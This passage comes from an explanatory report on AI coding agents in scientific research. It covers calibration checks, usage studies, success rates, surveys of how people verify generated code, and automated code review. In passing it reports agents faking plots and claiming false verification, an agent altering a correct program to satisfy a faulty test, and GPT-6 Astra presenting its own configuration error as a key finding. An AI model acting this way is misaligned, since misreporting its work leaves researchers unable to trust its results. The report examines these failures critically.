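Simulation-based calibration, which needs no reference program, revealed the faulty path. The researcher draws a parameter value at random from the range the statistical model assumes, simulates data with that value, and runs the program to estimate the value from the data. The program returns many possible values, and the researcher records where the true one ranks among them. If the program is correct, the true value falls at every rank equally often over many repetitions.

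With nine independent returned values, for instance, the true value has ten possible ranks, and each should occur about 100 times in 1,000 repetitions. If the program's estimates are systematically too low, the true value will rank near the top too often. Bai and Ho ran 500 to 1,000 repetitions per model, and the ranks were as expected once they had corrected the errors. This kind of check is particularly valuable for a new method, but someone has to know that it exists and which quantities to examine.

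The test itself can be wrong, as in one of the chip design conversations. In another project in the report, a check on edited DNA data raised a false alarm because of how it sampled the data, and the agent responded by changing a correct program.

### Published successes and uncounted failures

Anthropic and OpenAI sell the agents in these accounts and benefit when scientists see them succeed. Mishra-Sharma works for Anthropic, and several contributors to the field report are OpenAI employees. Schwartz wrote as a guest, and his detailed descriptions of faked plots and false verification reflect poorly on the product. These descriptions are more convincing than his estimate of the time saved, which he had no comparison for.

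Schwartz believes the work would have taken him three to five months alone, compared with two weeks using Claude, a roughly 6- to 11-fold difference that he describes as tenfold. His estimate may be good because he has long experience of such projects, but people often underestimate how long research will take. The two weeks also include the effort of working only through text prompts, a restriction an ordinary user would not have.

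Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues collected the eight accounts after the work was done and describe them as a narrow, selected view of current practice. They checked the accounts for consistency but did not reproduce every result. Earlier failures appear only in passing. One MHCflurry developer had abandoned an attempt with older models after a week, and another contributor's first attempts at a rewrite in 2025 also failed. Schwartz says most of the ambitious problems he has tried since his paper have not worked out.

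Eight finished projects are therefore weak evidence of how likely a scientist is to finish one. Records from many users can give better estimates of the success rate, although they contain less detail about each error.

The accounts also include only the errors that someone found, and none gives the counts needed to estimate how many remain. Suppose Schwartz had found 20 errors and GPT had found 15, with 10 in common. GPT would have found half of the errors Schwartz found, so its 15 would be about half of the total, which suggests 30 errors. Together they would have found 25, leaving about five. This assumes that the two searches were independent. Errors that both tend to miss, like the one with ln(4π), would make the true number higher than the estimate.

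No one repeated any of these projects without the expert. Schwartz's single request for the whole paper is a poor comparison because it also lacked the plan, the separate tasks and two weeks of computation. Zhou's repeated attempts at two physics algorithms controlled for such differences better, but a physicist took part in all of them.

Newer models might avoid many of the errors in these accounts. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a set of unpublished physics problems that would each take a leading researcher about a day. In September 2026, the best models solved about 60 percent of them without help, and GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly 90 percent. Schwartz used a model from 2025, so his list of its weaknesses is partly out of date. However, the physicists who set these problems already knew the answers, unlike a scientist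 working on an open question.

Even correct results may be of little scientific interest. In *Claude-shaped science* (2026), Schwartz describes BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations that he developed with Claude. Claude found applications for it in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. Many were technically correct but unremarkable at first, so Schwartz worked with specialists to apply the toolkit to questions that mattered in their fields.

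## Records of real use

Usage records include the sessions that people gave up on, unlike the scientists' published accounts. They can also cover far more users than an experiment. But nobody assigned those users to a way of working, and there is seldom a known answer to compare their programs with.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions run by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic left out automated runs and use through other companies' programming tools, so a person could respond during every session.

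### How a model rated users and outcomes

Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcript of each session and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-level scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely the user worded their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or the reverse.

The rating describes a person's grasp of one task, not their profession or general ability. An experienced engineer asking a first question about Rust is a beginner on this scale. An accountant who has never used Python is an expert if they state exactly which rules a script must enforce and notice the month-end case it gets wrong. The scale also gives credit for technical knowledge. In Anthropic's example of an expert request, the user knew the existing code and its technical environment very well.

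The model also judged whether the person had achieved their goal. A session was a "verified success" if the model judged it successful and found at least one hard sign of success, such as passing tests, the user's explicit confirmation, or a commit (a saved change to the code) that matched the task. Anthropic excluded the 7.7 percent of sessions that had no clear goal.

A session was counted as running into trouble if the transcript contained strong evidence of a problem, such as an error, a failed test, repeated attempts at the same thing or a complaint from the user.

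| Outcome | Novices | Higher levels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Gave up after trouble with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

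Another 62 percent of novice sessions reached at least partial success but either fell short of the full goal or had no hard evidence of reaching it, so the 15 percent in the first row does not imply an 85 percent failure rate. At the higher levels, about 60 percent of sessions fell into this middle group.

Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so by this measure a working knowledge of the task helped nearly as much as mastery.

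### Who made the decisions

Anthropic also had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. They made only about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

A typical session had about four exchanges. Claude took about five actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and wrote roughly 600 words after a message from a novice, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words after a message from an expert. Experts therefore got more work out of each instruction, though more actions also give the user more to check.

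Counting decisions gives each one equal weight and can miss those that nobody discussed. In the oscillator example, a classifier might treat the use of the explicit Euler method as a detail of execution, or not list it at all, although it ruined the result. So the 20 percent figure is a poor guide to how closely a physicist should follow the code.

Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent. This could be because agents repaired more of their own errors. The share spent on data analysis and writing also rose from about 10 to 20 percent, which would have lowered debugging's share even if code had broken just as often.

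### Does expertise cause the success?

Experts may bring tasks that are easier to complete. To account for this, Anthropic compared sessions that matched on type of work, subject, month, estimated value and whether the user had a software job. The percentages in the table include this adjustment, so differences in the general kind of work cannot explain them.

The estimated value is a model's guess at what the job would cost on a freelance marketplace, and Anthropic calls these prices coarse. Two jobs with the same price can differ greatly in how well defined they are. It is much easier to tell whether a script has merged two files by customer number than whether a tool has made sales data "more useful". If experts get more of the well-defined jobs, the comparison overstates how much their knowledge helps. But turning a vague wish into a definite task is part of what an expert contributes,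 so removing every difference in clarity would hide some of that benefit.

None of these controls compares the same person on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. People with high ratings might also be more patient, be more used to Claude Code, or choose stronger models. Anthropic accounted for model family when it compared the number of actions per message, but does not list it among the controls for success.

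The shared transcript is a more serious problem, because some behaviour can raise both ratings at once. Suppose that 60 percent of sessions succeed whatever the user's level. Experts often ask for a test run, so half of their successes leave a passing test in the transcript. Novices seldom ask, and only a quarter of theirs do. The rates of verified success would then be

0.60 × 0.50 = 30% for experts and

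0.60 × 0.25 = 15% for novices.

These are close to Anthropic's figures, although in this example the two groups' programs worked equally often.

Missing evidence can't explain the whole gap, since partial success requires no passing test or commit. The share of sessions that did not even partly succeed fell from 23 percent among novices to 8 or 9 percent at the intermediate level and above. But a model rated both the user and the result from the same transcript, so a confused conversation could lower both ratings.

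Anthropic checked its classifiers against automatic logs. The logs recorded changed lines in more than 90 percent of the sessions that the classifiers labelled as writing or changing code. This supports the classifiers' labels for the type of work but not their judgements of quality. The classifiers' results also matched those of a stronger model on most sessions, but two models can make the same mistake. To protect users' privacy, the researchers did not read individual transcripts, so they could not check doubtful cases by hand.

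The comparison of sessions in trouble, 4 percent against 15 percent, is even harder to interpret. A complaint from the user counts as trouble, so a session may be included because an expert objected to a small slip, even if the work was going fairly well. Anthropic notes that the average value of troubled sessions roughly doubles from the bottom of the expertise scale to the top, and suggests that part of the gap may be because novices get stuck on routine problems and experts on hard ones. But hard problems are usually more difficult to rescue, so this difference could equally make the benefit of expertise look smaller than it is. Comparing sessions of similar value only partly corrects for the difference in difficulty.

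### Passing tests, commits and correct results

Even a perfect classifier could not tell from a commit whether a program is correct, because faulty code can be committed too. Passing tests are better evidence, but an agent's tests can share the program's errors, as some of the finite element tests did. *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) treats weak test suites as a recurring risk in evaluating systems that repair code.

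Whether a user confirms success depends on the errors they notice. A novice may thank Claude for a plausible but wrong plot, and the session then counts as a verified success. An expert who sees the mistake will object, and the objection counts as evidence of failure. In such cases, noticing errors lowers the measured success of more careful users, so the true gap in correct programs could be wider than the gap in verified success.

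This weakness may also partly explain why the difference between intermediate and expert users is small. Schwartz needed hours to confirm that the jet function in Claude's formula was wrong. A session that ended before then could have looked successful. Deep knowledge is most useful against such silent errors, which are hard to detect from a transcript.

Anthropic's analysis is therefore good evidence that people who show that they understand their task reach a satisfactory stopping point more often. It gives only a rough idea of how much their knowledge contributed, and very little information about scientific correctness.

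### Subject knowledge and coding skill

Anthropic compared people in software jobs with people in other fields by having a model infer each user's occupation from their files and vocabulary, which was possible in about 70 percent of sessions. In sessions that changed at least one line of code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time and everyone else 29 percent. The rates of at least partial success were 89 and 88 percent.

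Managers had the highest rate of verified success among the ten largest occupational groups, slightly above software engineers. This may be because they are good at directing an agent, but Anthropic points out that they may also be more likely to say when they have got what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

Anthropic concludes that knowing a subject well matters more than being able to write code. The small gap between occupations only partly supports this, because job titles indicate coding skill only roughly. Many physicists and biologists program regularly, and scientists were one of the largest groups outside software. Accountants or lawyers who try a coding agent are probably not typical of their professions. Still, the result makes it unlikely that a scientist needs a software engineer's training to finish most everyday tasks with an agent.

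### Engineers' reviews at Atlassian

In 2024, Atlassian, which makes project management software, tested a system that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues called HULA, for "human-in-the-loop LLM-based agents". *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes how it brought people's corrections into planning and coding inside an issue tracker, the software that teams use to record bugs and planned changes. An engineer could refine the agent's plan, then review the code it wrote and give it further guidance. Anthropic's records do not separate reviews of plans from reviews of code.

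*AppLooper* (2026) reports that the engineers felt HULA could reduce the effort of planning and coding for some straightforward tasks, but still had concerns about the quality of the code. An agent can follow a sound plan and still write poor code, so the second review is necessary even after the plan is approved. These are perceptions of a system built on 2024 models, and current models would probably produce fewer of the faults that worried the engineers.

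*AppLooper* cites research by Mozannar and colleagues showing that reading, judging and validating generated code takes extra time and interaction. *Loop Engineering* addresses this by focusing people's attention on a few decisions with serious consequences. This saves work if the team can tell beforehand which decisions those are. In a scientific program, one of them may involve a convention that nobody thought to mention.

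Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* usually limited the risk to large production systems by giving agents only small, well-bounded tasks. One participant described tasks that take an agent between a few dozen seconds and a minute. A high success rate in usage records may therefore reflect developers' caution in choosing tasks as well as the agent's ability.

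### Research tasks that agents finished unaided

OpenAI studied how its own researchers use coding agents, often for much longer tasks, and published two reports in 2026 under the main title *Research acceleration*. The November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents completed tasks without human intervention. The table gives its main figures, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The hours are estimates of how long a person would have needed.

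| Task | Period in 2026 | Finished unaided |
|---|---|---:|
| Two to four hours of human work | March | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work | October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | March | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | October | 35% |
| Monitoring the training of a model for problems | August to mid-October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs finished models and serves their answers | August to mid-October | 25% |

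The rates for both lengths of task at least doubled in seven months. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed the tasks they gave to agents, so the increase does not measure improvement in the agents alone.

The difference between types of task is as large as the change over time. Monitoring a training run means watching for signs of trouble in a process that other people have set up, while code for serving models has to work correctly and quickly within a large existing system. Serving tasks may also take longer on average, which would account for some of the difference. Either way, an overall success rate would mislead a researcher deciding whether to supervise a particular job.

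Some tasks that agents did not finish unaided still succeeded with human help. According to OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. In March, agents finished 13 of every 100 such tasks unaided. If more than half of that month's successes also involved human intervention, agents finished more than 13 others with help, for a total of more than 26 of every 100.

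This estimate is rough because OpenAI changed its method between the reports. It also doesn't account for the possibility that some of those agents would have succeeded without the interventions.

A model classified the outcomes, as in Anthropic's study. For the September figures, OpenAI used only tasks whose outcome it could establish. These tasks are probably easier to check than the rest of a researcher's work, so the published rates may not apply to problems whose answer is hard to recognize.

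The September report also describes researchers at OpenAI asking colleagues for less help. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions. Posts in a main internal channel for technical help also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Agents apparently now provide some of the help with research software faults that colleagues used to give.

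By mid-August, agents in the research organization did 3.1 standard workdays of work for every human workday, but very little of what they wrote was high-level planning. According to OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

### Work that Epoch AI's staff graded

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work and had people grade the output against the standard it expects of employees. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

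In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 percent of the requirements. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

Epoch repeated the test in November with six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

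A model can meet most of the requirements on average and still finish no tasks, because the risks of failure add up, as in the ten-step program. If it met each of ten requirements 65 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all ten only about 1 percent of the time.

Complete success was also less likely because Epoch kept only tasks that the models could not yet do. It dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

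Epoch's results are compatible with OpenAI's 46 percent because the two groups chose and judged tasks differently. OpenAI's researchers chose jobs they thought an agent could handle, and a model decided whether the agent had succeeded. Epoch started from work its staff do regularly, and people who knew what good work looks like checked each requirement. Epoch's method is more informative about quality, but it covers one organization and a few tasks, only some of which involve programming.

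The models in the October round did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required judgement. They could propose promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 had many examples to follow but put too much information into one chart, which made it hard to read.

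In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that is closer to the silent errors in scientific programs. While evaluating other models, it set their output length limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A researcher who knew how such limits work would have checked the setting before drawing conclusions from the missing answers.

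## Surveys of how generated code is checked

Usage records can show that a session ended with a passing test or a commit, but rarely whether the user compared the output with a reference result. Expert supervision depends on such checks. Researchers can ask users about them directly in surveys, but the answers cover only what users remember and choose to report.

### What scientists reported about one task

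In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 accounts written in July and August 2025 by scientists who program. Each respondent described one recent task for which they had used an AI tool and how they had decided whether the output was acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues could classify 506 of the accounts, nearly all from the United States and 41 percent from student research assistants.

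The most common tasks were data handling (24 percent of accounts), visualization (20 percent), debugging (17 percent), mathematical or scientific computing (12 percent) and statistical analysis (11 percent). Respondents often knew which operation they wanted but not how to write it in a particular library, so many used the tool to find out.

The table shows how they judged the result. An account could mention several checks.

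| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---:|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Looked at the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Relied on knowledge of the field or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation, published work or reference code | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with an earlier or known result | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI tool to explain the code | 2.8% |
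| Asked a colleague or supervisor | 2.0% |
| Checked the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |
| Compared the output with another AI tool's | 0.4% |

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish evidence that stays within the exchange between the person and the tool from evidence at least partly independent of it, such as a reference program, a hand calculation or another person's review. The rows for outside references, known results, colleagues and hand calculations add up to 99 accounts. Some accounts may appear in more than one row, so at most a fifth of respondents mentioned a check of this kind.

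Whether that is too few depends on the task. Someone who asks for a thicker line on a plot can see whether it worked, but a table that has lost records in a merge may look normal. Of the data handling accounts, 26 of 121 mentioned running the code and nothing else, as did 31 of 88 for debugging and 7 of 59 for mathematical and scientific computing.

The debugging figure is hard to interpret because the accounts do not show why the error messages disappeared. The tool may have corrected a misspelled name, or it may have changed the calculation and turned a crash into a silent error.

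A few respondents used stronger checks that took little effort. One made two small data files with obvious right answers and ran the code on them. Another used a small dataset with a known regression result. Time pressure and complexity made careful checking less likely, and one respondent admitted reading less of the code as a project became longer and more complicated.

### Confidence and programming experience

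Respondents also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in doing the task without AI, in the tool's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the output. Confidence in working alone rose with years of programming, while confidence in the tool was about the same at every experience level. On average, respondents were more confident in themselves than in the tool only if they had more than roughly four years of programming experience.

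Beginners therefore had less confidence in their own ability than experienced programmers did, but did not trust AI more. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that beginners may use the tools for work they could not do alone, while experienced programmers use them to save time on work they could. Trust in the tool may be constant across experience levels partly because of the survey question, since people seldom use a tool for tasks they expect it to fail at.

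The number of checks people reported was unrelated to their programming experience, and so was their choice among the common checks. Beginners would seem to need outside checks more, because a person who could have written the program has some idea of what it should contain. Experienced people may still see more in the same plot. The study also measured years of programming rather than knowledge of a subject, so a senior biologist who had just learned Python would count as inexperienced.

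Respondents' confidence in their evaluation was almost uncorrelated with the number of checks they reported (0.05). It correlated more strongly with their confidence in the tool (0.33) and in doing the task alone (0.30). Squaring the correlations shows that confidence in the evaluation shared 0.25 percent of its variation with the number of checks and 11 percent with confidence in the tool.

Trust in the tool may be replacing checking, or a few written sentences may be too crude a measure of checking to reveal a real connection. Either way, a colleague who says the code is fine tells us little about what they compared it with.

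### Experienced developers working with agents

Professional developers reported much closer supervision. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 developers for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025. All had at least three years of professional experience and used coding agents, whereas most of the scientists used ChatGPT. The title refers to vibe coding, which means trusting the AI and not carefully reviewing its code.

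Eleven of the 13 observed developers were doing more than debugging, and all eleven controlled the design by writing a plan, revising the agent's plan or having the agent polish their own. Two of the plans had about 70 steps, but the developers using them never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. One developer set out three steps for a new feature and told the agent to do only the first. The median across all 13 developers was 1.8 steps per request.

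Nine developers reviewed every change the agent made. They were working in areas they knew, although the paper is inconsistent about one developer. Three others had unfamiliar tasks and let the agent lead the implementation. They watched its decisions and tested how the program behaved, but did not necessarily read its code. Two of them refused to let it install certain packages. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and used the agent for explanations.

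In this small group, the people who knew the field also read the code most closely. A scientist using an agent in an unfamiliar field may have to check the program by its behaviour, as Mishra-Sharma did with the cosmology solver. This works much better when there is a trusted program to compare it with.

The survey answers fit the observations. Twenty-eight respondents said agents were suitable for following a well-defined plan, and two disagreed. Fifteen said agents were unsuitable for business logic or tasks that need knowledge of a field, and two said they were suitable. Sixty-five of the 99 respondents said their own expertise was critical to using agents well.

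### What self-reports leave out

The contrast between scientists and developers comes partly from how the studies were done. Huang and colleagues could watch a developer read each change, while O'Brien and colleagues could count only the checks that respondents wrote down. About 29 percent of the scientists said elsewhere in the survey that they regularly used unit tests, ten times the share who mentioned automated tests when describing their checks. Some may test only their important code, and others may have run tests without mentioning them. O'Brien and colleagues also counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the respondent clearly meant a set of tests.

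Other biases work in the opposite direction. People may exaggerate their diligence in a survey, and a developer may review more carefully with two researchers watching. The developers in the survey were also unusual. Huang and colleagues wrote to 4,141 people who had been active in AI-related projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and 6 percent replied. Those who replied were unlikely to include anyone who had tried agents and given up.

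Neither study established whether the programs were correct. A developer can miss a silent error even after reading every change, and a program may be correct even if the scientist only ran it. One developer said that a migration had taken three days instead of two weeks and that the team had not caught a bug since, but bugs may have gone unnoticed.

People can misjudge even their own speed. Huang and colleagues cite a trial by Becker and colleagues in which 16 experienced developers believed AI tools had made them 20 percent faster, when they were 19 percent slower. The tools have improved greatly since that trial in early 2025, but the gap between what the developers believed and what the trial measured is a reason to be careful with any survey of this kind.

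### Errors in published research code

Scientists made coding errors before they had language models. In the *Nature* audit that Singh and colleagues cite, 26 of the 110 economics and political science articles (24 percent) had substantive coding errors. These included duplicate observations, wrongly coded treatment variables (which record, for example, who was exposed to a policy) and statistical models that differed from those described in the text.

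Of the articles, 85 percent were computationally reproducible, so only 16 or 17 were not. Even if all of those contained errors, at least nine of the 26 articles with errors were reproducible.

*Error Injection in Task-Based Image Quality Pipelines* demonstrates the same problem with six defects planted in software for evaluating images. The defects distorted the main result by up to 90 percent, but the usual safeguards, such as a fixed random seed and a stored expected output, detected none of them. Comparing results with a stored output does not reveal a defect if the faulty program produced that output.

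The 24 percent figure is a useful baseline for AI-assisted work, but error rates vary widely with the method and the definition of an error. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes a report in *The Economist* on two automated reviews. In one, Refine, a company that verifies research, reviewed papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026, and a person looked over them for serious errors. In the other, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, at the University of Zurich, used an AI verifier to check papers that AI had written. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, applied an automated workflow to replication packages, the data and code that accompany published articles.

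| What the reviewers examined | What they counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---:|
| 110 published articles (*Nature* audit) | Substantive coding errors | 24% |
| 100 accepted papers | At least one grave error | 10% |
| 4,452 replication packages | Any discrepancy the workflow flagged | 78% |
| 1,000 papers written by AI | At least one severe error | 84% |

The reviewers used different procedures for the second and fourth rows, so the figures don't show that AI makes eight times as many serious errors as economists do. *The Economist* warns that the two exercises are not directly comparable. A fair comparison would put human and AI papers through the same review without telling the reviewer which was which.

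### Review on demand at the World Bank

Automated review is attractive because experts have little time to check other people's code. At the World Bank, colleagues used to review one another's code with standard checklists, but only about 15 people took part each quarter because it was hard to find time and coordinate reviews. Singh and colleagues turned the checklists into a package of instructions for an AI agent, with more than 60 checks that a researcher can run at any time.

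The review has two phases. In the first, the researcher confirms that the folder contains no confidential data, and the agent reads the code and documentation. It doesn't open data, run programs or change files. It then writes a report that gives each problem's location and severity, a recommended next step, and one of three labels:

| Can the agent fix it? | What the label means |
|---|---|
| Yes | The repair is mechanical, and the agent can make it once the researcher approves |
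| Conditional | The researcher has to supply a fact or a decision first |
| No | The repair requires an analytical judgment, such as defining the sample or choosing a model |

The second phase starts only after the researcher has chosen which problems to fix. The agent makes the changes under version control so the researcher can inspect and reverse them.

A problem's severity depends on how much it could affect the research, and its label depends on who can repair it. A problem that could be fixed by changing one word can therefore be severe and beyond the agent's authority to repair. For example, a study of school meals might leave out children who changed schools. The agent could quickly delete the line that excludes them, but only the researcher can decide whether they belong in the study.

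The agent can recognize a risky merge command, but because it does not look at the data, it cannot tell whether the command matched the wrong records. Singh and colleagues tried the review on a small artificial package containing three errors, and it flagged all three, along with a file path written directly into the code. This shows that the review can find the kinds of errors its checklist describes, but the test was very small.

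The World Bank's *AI 4 Coding*, a set of training slides, recommends using a fresh AI session for verification because the original agent tends to confirm its own work. It also advises researchers to give the AI links to codebooks and other references, because it otherwise invents plausible but wrong definitions of variables. A fresh session does not remove knowledge gaps that models share. In Schwartz's physics calculation, for example, three models missed the same terms.

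*How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, November 2026) reports that Claude writes and reviews about 90 percent of the team's code. The article recommends property tests, which check a rule that every output must obey, and differential tests, which compare two versions of a program. Conservation of energy in the oscillator example is such a rule, and the comparison with CLASS was a differential test.

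### Detection and false alarms

How far such reviews can replace an expert depends on their recall, which is the share of real errors they find, and their precision, which is the share of their findings that are real errors. A reviewer that flagged every line of a program would have perfect recall but would be useless, because it wouldn't narrow down where the errors are.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's benchmark focuses on recall, the share of known errors that a model finds. They developed a codebook of possible errors in policy research and tested 80 combinations of models and settings on papers with known errors. In July 2026, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99 percent of the errors in papers with one error each. Finding half of the errors cost about a ninetieth of what it had a year earlier.

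An expert judged the findings of an older model, Codex 5.5, to measure their precision. Without a matching figure for the newer model, a user cannot tell how much work its findings will create.

Suppose that 24 of 100 programs contain an error, as in the *Nature* audit, and that a reviewer flags 99 percent of the faulty programs and 20 percent of the sound ones. The reviewer flags about 24 faulty programs and 15 sound ones, for a precision of 61 percent. If only five of the 100 programs are faulty, the reviewer flags those five and 19 sound ones, and precision falls to 21 percent. The expert therefore spends more time on false alarms as the code improves.

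In November 2026, astronomers encountered a widely shared analysis that had used Claude Opus 5.5 to identify 872 "major errors" in published papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that experts quickly recognized many of them as the AI's own mistakes. The first listed error was a claim that simulations of galaxies matched observations. Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, considered the claim perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and found that the proposed correction relied too heavily on a single calibration that the field generally avoids. Torrey looked at only a few of the 872 items, in papers he knew, so his review does not show what share of them were real errors.

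Even genuine findings take time to read. Refine's review flagged 4,158 issues in 100 papers, most of them less serious than a coding error that changes the result. If an expert needed five minutes to judge each one, an average paper's issues would take about three and a half hours.

### Planted errors and unknown ones

To measure recall, researchers need to know where the errors are, and the simplest way to know is to plant them. Planted errors can be quite realistic, like the three in the World Bank's artificial package, which are mistakes that people commonly make. But researchers can only plant errors they have thought of, and the errors that survive in research code are often ones that nobody thought to look for.

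Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott acknowledge that their codebook does not cover every error and that their results apply only to the kinds it classifies. They also found that recall drops when a paper contains several errors. This matters a lot in practice because their verifier found errors in all 1,000 AI-written papers. Researchers also cannot use the verifiers' stated confidence to decide which papers a person should read, because it does not yet reliably indicate whether the verifiers are right.

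Errors from real projects are not artificial, but they introduce a different bias. OpenAI tested its automated code reviewer on serious problems that people had already found and the code's author had confirmed. The reviewer caught a large share of them, although its performance fell more quickly on AI-written code than on human-written code when it had less computation. As OpenAI points out, such a test cannot show whether any new problems the reviewer reports are real, so a person has to judge those. The test also leaves out problems that both people and the reviewer miss.

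An experiment by Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University, which Cowen also quotes from *The Economist*, suggests that people still contribute most by locating flaws. In papers on economic theory, AI made it easier to check a suspected flaw but did not reliably replace the human judgment that found it. Similarly, in Schwartz's physics project, Claude could carry out the standard checks, but Schwartz had to name them.
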